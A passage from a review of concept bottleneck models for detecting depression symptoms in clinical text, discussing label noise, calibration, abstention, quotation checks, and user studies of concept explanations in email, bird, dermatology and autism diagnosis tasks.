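| 20% | 0.85 | 71.9% | 0.89 | 79.3% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 68.1% | 0.80 | 78.4% |
| 40% | 0.65 | 68.2% | 0.70 | 78.0% |

At the highest noise level, the model trained with the new objective lost only 2 points of species accuracy, but its concept AUC fell more than halfway to chance. The method therefore preserves species accuracy far better than it preserves the concept predictions used to explain the classifications.

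Park and colleagues tested three other remedies on bird classification. Label smoothing trains the model towards softer targets, such as 0.9 instead of 1. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to the loss that limits the influence of labels the model finds very unlikely. With 20% of labels flipped, both gave a concept accuracy of about 87%, below the 91.6% of ordinary training, although the researchers had tuned each method separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network settings where small changes do little harm, reached 92.7%. But it had little effect on the final answers, and with 40% of labels flipped it raised species accuracy only from 4% to 5%.

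The sizes of these effects won't transfer to depression. Random noise cannot reduce the accuracy of a diagnosis with two possible answers to 4%, and fewer errors can accumulate across nine symptoms than across 112 bird features. Annotators of clinical text also don't flip labels at random. If they consistently misread denials, for example, no robust loss can help, because the model learns the wrong label as easily as the correct one.

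### Calibrated probabilities and abstention

If calibrated, the insomnia detector would output 0.47 after a detection and 0.02 otherwise. From the 0.47 alone, a clinician could see not to rely on the detection. Calibration also corrects the shrunken slope. The average outcome differs between the two groups by 0.45β and the calibrated output differs by 0.45, so a linear model fitted to the calibrated output recovers β.

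The repair fails with correlated symptoms if each output is calibrated separately. In the example with low mood and fatigue, calibrating the low-mood reading halves it, which doubles its weight to 0.78β but leaves the false weight on fatigue at 0.37β. The false weight disappears only if the estimate of low mood also takes fatigue into account. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* likewise advises including every important covariate in regression calibration, the most popular correction in nutrition research.

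Both repairs need a set of texts with trustworthy labels. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that researchers largely ignore the classifiers' errors. It also tested several corrections that combine the classifier's output with hand-coded texts.

Calibration only matches the outputs to the annotators' labels. If the annotators share a misunderstanding of loss of interest, a calibrated output will reproduce it. An output can also be calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated in each group. In the example where insomnia is equally common with and without depression, 66% of all detections are correct if the groups are the same size, compared with 53% among depressed patients and 87% among the others.

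Some methods that reduce noise also make the probabilities harder to interpret. Under Penaloza and colleagues' update formula, if annotators mark a symptom in 90% of indistinguishable texts, the output for that symptom would settle at 0.75, where the upward and downward steps balance. This lower number may usefully discourage overconfidence, but it is not the probability of the symptom.

A program that can abstain uses the probabilities to decide when to give no answer. Skirzyński and colleagues required their Sudoku checker to be right on 99% of the boards it decided and to leave the rest to a person. With clear images, the standard concept model decided 80% of the boards, and an ordinary network decided 3%. With blurry images, the concept model decided 59%. When a person verified up to three of the 27 concepts on each undecided board, the concept model's share rose to 84% with clear images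 and 71% with blurry ones.

A clinical system could likewise leave a symptom blank if its output is near 0.5, or withhold the diagnosis if too many outputs are. This check would catch uncertain predictions but miss errors where the output is far from 0.5. For example, all five false symptoms of the man with the antidepressant might have outputs above 0.9, so his case would pass.

### Quotations for each symptom

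A system can also report only the symptoms it can support with a quoted passage. This is the best protection against symptoms inferred from a general impression, because the system would have to find five separate passages about the man with the antidepressant. The quotes also make common errors easier to see, such as attributing a sister's symptom to the patient.

To see how much this might help, suppose that checking the quotations removes 80% of the false detections in the insomnia example and wrongly removes 5% of the true ones. The share of detections that are right would rise from 47% to 81%, and sensitivity would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76. (Both removal rates are invented.)

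The check cannot find a symptom that the predictor missed, because a missed symptom has no quotation to read. It also does not show that the output depended on the quoted passage; showing that would require a deletion test. If the predictor reported insomnia because of the word "depression", it may also report insomnia for another patient whose note contains that word but who sleeps well. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a related problem in its experiments, where some concept models had high concept accuracy but relied internally on mixed or fragmented evidence.

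### Rechecking the symptoms that matter most

People rarely have time to check every symptom in every text. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports earlier work that found the choice of concepts to correct matters far more than their number. In the bird experiments by Park and colleagues with 20% of labels flipped, correcting five randomly chosen concepts per bird raised accuracy from 50% to 56%. Correcting the five whose outputs were closest to 0.5 raised it to 71%, and correcting ten such concepts raised it to 82%. With 40% of labels flipped, correcting ten raised accuracy only from 4% to 11%, because the final layer was also wrong.

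Ranking by uncertainty has the same weakness as abstention, since it puts confident errors at the bottom of the list. Ranking by weight might waste half of the effort on relabelling a symptom that has no effect, as in the example with low mood and fatigue, where the two weights are nearly equal. For depression, it makes more sense to start from the diagnostic rule and check low mood and loss of interest first, because the DSM-5 requires one of them and annotators find them hard to label.

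The people or programs that do the checking also make mistakes, and the effect depends on which concepts they get wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second test with pictures of invented robots, which a model had to sort into two types by their body parts. They compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers on knees alone, the gains swapped as well. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a reviewer, human or machine.

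Removing an unreliable concept can also limit how much corrections help. The model in this test detected knees no better than chance, and forcing the weight on knees to zero made it more accurate before any corrections. Correcting every concept then improved the model without that weight by only 1 or 2 points, while the unrestricted model improved by about 8 and became the more accurate of the two. A designer who drops loss of interest because the program detects it badly would likewise prevent clinicians from supplying it.

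Another option is to treat each correction as evidence that may be wrong. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes tests in which simulated users gave wrong answers 10% or 20% of the time. With 20% wrong answers on the bird dataset, a model that allowed for such mistakes reached an AUC of 93.7 out of 100, while the other models reached at most 84.0. A clinician might be surprised that a correction had only a partial effect, so the system would have to show how it used the correction.

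### Right diagnoses with wrong symptoms

Most quality checks start from wrong diagnoses, so they miss cases where the diagnosis is correct but the symptoms given for it are false. Abstention doesn't catch these cases if the outputs are confident, and a robust loss may even make them more common by keeping diagnoses accurate while the symptom predictions get worse. A reader can spot a false symptom by checking the quotations, but a busy clinician who already agrees with the diagnosis has little reason to read them.

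A symptom error matters even when the diagnosis is correct. A clinician may prescribe sleeping pills to a patient with depression who doesn't have insomnia, or fail to ask about suicide because the program missed the sentence that mentioned it. To find such errors, researchers have to take a random sample of correctly diagnosed patients and compare every symptom output, including the low ones, with a careful reading of the text.

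## Studies of people using concept explanations

A clinician may ignore a list of predicted symptoms, or may read it and still make the wrong decision. Researchers measure whether people like an explanation, how often they agree with the model, or how often their decisions are correct. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another.

For example, suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, each of whom either has the condition or does not. A doctor who overrules the model on 20 patients agrees with it 80% of the time, but gets 90 diagnoses right if 15 of those decisions are correct and only 70 if 5 are.

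### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of concept bottleneck models as decision aids. Of the 705 people in their final sample, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. For each task, the model detected six yes-or-no concepts and computed its answer from them. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

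Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They randomly assigned each person to see no model output, only the model's label, the label and the detected concepts, or the label and concepts they could switch on and off to see how the label changed.

| Correct answers | Alone | Label only | Label and fixed concepts | Label and editable concepts |
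|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In the email task, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none. In the bird task, only the two kinds that included concepts helped significantly. But people who saw concepts did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the label in either task. Copying the label every time would have scored 80%, and the best groups beat that by only about 3 points.

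Fixed concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes in the email task. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference just reached statistical significance. Judging from the overall figures, both groups scored about 87% when the model was right, so the concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more correct ones.

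The bird task shows no such protection. When the model was wrong, the overall figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time on their own, 55% with the label, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with editable concepts. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that fixed concepts made people more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right, perhaps because few of them knew enough about sparrows to question its predictions.

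The bird results may understate the benefit of support. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for this task, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed had been working alone, so the people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average.

### How people edited the concepts

People who could edit the concepts changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones in the email task, and 33% and 5% in the bird task. They evidently recognised some errors but left most of them in place, and about a third of them never changed a concept.

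Editing made no difference to accuracy on emails. People were right on 82% of the items where they had changed a concept and 83% of the others. On birds, the figures were 88% and 79%. When the researchers left out everyone who had never edited a concept, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%. This was better than the 79% with the label alone, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

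This is the study's main evidence that editing helps, but it is weak. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but removing the least active people from only one group made them less comparable, because careful people may both edit more and classify better. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, where careful people should also have had an advantage. That is a reasonable reply, although care may matter more in an unfamiliar task.

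Trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three supported groups, either overall or on any of the eight questions. After the researchers excluded people who had never edited, answers to one question differed. People with editable concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 against 4 in the email task and 4 against 5 in the bird task. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same question differed in both tasks, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one for accuracy.

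Lower trust may be appropriate if someone has just seen the model make mistakes, but it does harm when a wrong concept leads a person to reject a correct answer. Bogani and colleagues looked for this harm in the bird task. People shown fixed concepts seemed less likely to follow a correct label as the number of wrong concepts beside it rose, while people who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the decline in the fixed-concept group was not significant by itself, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

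### From emails to symptoms

The email task is closer than the bird task to identifying symptoms in clinical text. People had to interpret language, and they already had some experience of the problem. The email concepts were also more open to dispute. When two of the researchers labeled the test items independently, they initially agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. A striped chest is easy to see in a photograph, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an email creates time pressure or a note shows loss of interest, even after rereading it.

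Language models produced the original concept labels for the emails, so some of the concepts that people changed may have been wrong even though they were counted as correct. This could also help explain why editing did not improve people's answers.

If the email result carries over, clinicians would benefit from seeing predicted symptoms mainly when the diagnosis is wrong, and would benefit little from editing them. But neither task shows what clinicians would do. The participants were members of the British public, paid £1.30 with a possible small bonus for accuracy, and they had to choose one of two equally common answers every time. A clinician knows the diagnostic criteria, often looks for conditions that most patients do not have, and can ask the patient another question before deciding.

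### Dermatologists and named skin features

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 skin features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten images. All 12 participants could edit the features, and half also saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model's predictions.

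The doctors were right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. This does not show that the features helped them, because the study did not test doctors working without the model, with only its label, or with features they could not edit. Bogani and colleagues make the same criticism. These doctors might have scored 78% or better without the model.

Seven doctors made 93 edits in total. The edits generally made the features more accurate but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate overall. Only 14 edits changed a diagnosis. Koh and colleagues had found large gains from corrections, but their program replaced predictions with the reference values automatically. Real experts correct only a few features, and these may not be the ones the model relies on.

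On images where the doctors edited a feature, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the doctors judged better how far to trust the model, because 66% is closer to its accuracy of 70%. However, doctors may have edited features because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Agreeing at a rate close to the model's accuracy also helps only if doctors agree on the images the model diagnosed correctly. The doctors who edited features were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

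The same researchers had 104 other people play blackjack with advice from a model, and this time some of them saw only the advice. Also showing concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly increase the share of correct moves any further.

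Afterwards, the players rated the quality of the explanations. With the accurate model, the average rating was 0.78 out of 1 among players who had seen concepts and 0.74 among those who had received no explanation, so such ratings are poor evidence that an explanation is good.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group of 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles twice. They saw the model's diagnosis the first time, and the second time they also saw named features of the lesion and the regions where the model had found them. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

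The features always came second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images again. The dermatologists' agreement with the model also rose the second time, from 86% to 87% of the cases with eye-tracking data. The model's balanced accuracy on its own test images was 86.5%, higher than theirs, so following it more often could have raised their accuracy even if the features did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

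The model also predicted the features and the diagnosis in separate output layers. If the features did help, they did so even though the diagnosis was not computed from them.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. The system in that experiment displayed every feature it predicted, including doubtful ones, while the later system displayed only its most confident predictions. The researchers suggest that this difference may be one reason for the later system's better result. A symptom display could also show only the most confident predictions, but it would then hide weak evidence that might contradict the diagnosis.

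### Explanations from a biased model

The most important safety test is whether an explanation protects people from a bad model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine invented or adapted case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

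Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians a standard model's predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over baseline. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this harm.

These explanations were image-based, so the result does not show whether a list of symptoms would protect clinicians better. Clinicians can check such a list against the patient's notes, but it protects only those who do.

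### An autism tool that applies the DSM-5 rule

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing symptom outputs from clinical text. Its program, ADIS, labels each sentence in a child's records with any of seven DSM-5 criteria for autism that the sentence seems to describe. For example, it underlines "He does not interact much with other children" as evidence for the first criterion. It then counts the criteria and applies the DSM-5 rule to suggest whether the child has autism. A slider sets how probable a label must be for the program to accept it, and the suggestion changes accordingly.

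The design therefore has two of the safeguards discussed earlier: a quotation for each symptom and a diagnostic rule that anyone can follow. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the program and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

| Decisions | Trainees | Clinicians with completed training | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 13 of 20 right | 15 of 22 | 28 of 42 (67%) |
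| With ADIS | 11 of 20 | 13 of 22 | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| With ADIS, correct suggestion | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| With ADIS, wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The difference between 67% and 57% is only four decisions and could easily be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat higher with the program, at 1.33 against 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Ninety percent of participants thought most people would learn to use the program very quickly. Participants liked the program and seemed more confident with it, but there is no sign that it improved their decisions.

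Leroy and colleagues conclude that such support can help inexperienced clinicians when its suggestion is correct. However, trainees were right 69% of the time with a correct suggestion and 65% without the program, which is hardly an improvement. They also report that trainees and trained clinicians responded differently to wrong suggestions. Trainees accepted all four they saw, which is worrying, but the comparison involves only ten decisions about two children.

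In one of those two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while ADIS suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six people who used the program on this case decided correctly, and only three of the six who read the text without it. Some readers evidently missed or disregarded a plain statement of the diagnosis, so clinicians may also miss a single wrongly labelled sentence.

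The measure of accuracy is also questionable. An expert's diagnosis of autism served as the correct answer, but the participants were deciding whether to refer a child, and a doctor may sensibly refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

Several participants asked for clearer links to the DSM-5 criteria and for the program to mark features not associated with autism. The second request is especially useful because showing only the evidence for a diagnosis gives readers little help in challenging it.

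### Explanations that experts like

Other studies ask experts to judge symptom explanations without measuring their decisions. In *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026), psychiatrists rated a language model's reasons for deciding whether a sentence showed a depressive symptom. The reasons averaged 3.15 for agreement with the DSM-5 and 2.52 for clinical usefulness, so reasons that fit the manual may still be of limited use. Their quality depended strongly on whether the decision was right. This is encouraging because clinicians could treat a poor reason as a sign that the symptom is wrong.

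In *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization*, three psychiatrists compared anonymous symptom summaries with the interviews behind them. They preferred one set of summaries, most strongly on correctness (whether the interview supported the symptoms described). This is better evidence than a general satisfaction rating, because the psychiatrists could check the summaries against the interviews. But like the clinicians who rated BC-LLM's concepts, they did not use the explanations to make a diagnosis.

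*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
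| Explanations are useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Trust or confidence increases | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions improve | 34 | 23 |
| Explanations reduce acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Even the 23 positive results on decisions may partly reflect the predictions rather than the explanations, because some of these studies compared clinicians who had an explained prediction with clinicians who had no prediction. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separates the two effects. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

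Ud Din and colleagues consider concept-based explanations promising, but only six of the 51 studies used them. In one, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts, whereas studies of heat maps for prostate scans had found no such benefit. In another, concept scores and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence in the model's predictions, both wrong and right.

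The two studies that reduced acceptance of wrong predictions both made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. A symptom display could do the first by listing denied and unmentioned symptoms beside those that support the diagnosis. Nobody seems to have tested this with a text classifier.

### Use in routine care

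There appear to be no published observations of clinicians using symptom-level explanations of a text classifier in routine care. Ud Din and colleagues excluded clinical text from their review, and only four of the 51 studies they reviewed took place in a real or nearly real clinical setting.

In one of the four studies, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions for chest x-rays, with heat maps, while they were treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study tested explanations that were closer to symptom explanations. Across six hospitals, 46 clinicians used a fetal ultrasound system that based its explanations on anatomical landmarks and image quality, and they judged these explanations useful in practice in about three quarters of cases. These ratings do not show that diagnoses became more accurate.

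Patients could also see these outputs. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* reports a survey of 500 people about an imaginary program that was 80% accurate at detecting problems with sleep, eating and concentration. Of those surveyed, 53% said they would question their mental health professional's assessment if the program disagreed with it. But a program that was right 80% of the time about each symptom would often be wrong about at least one of the three.
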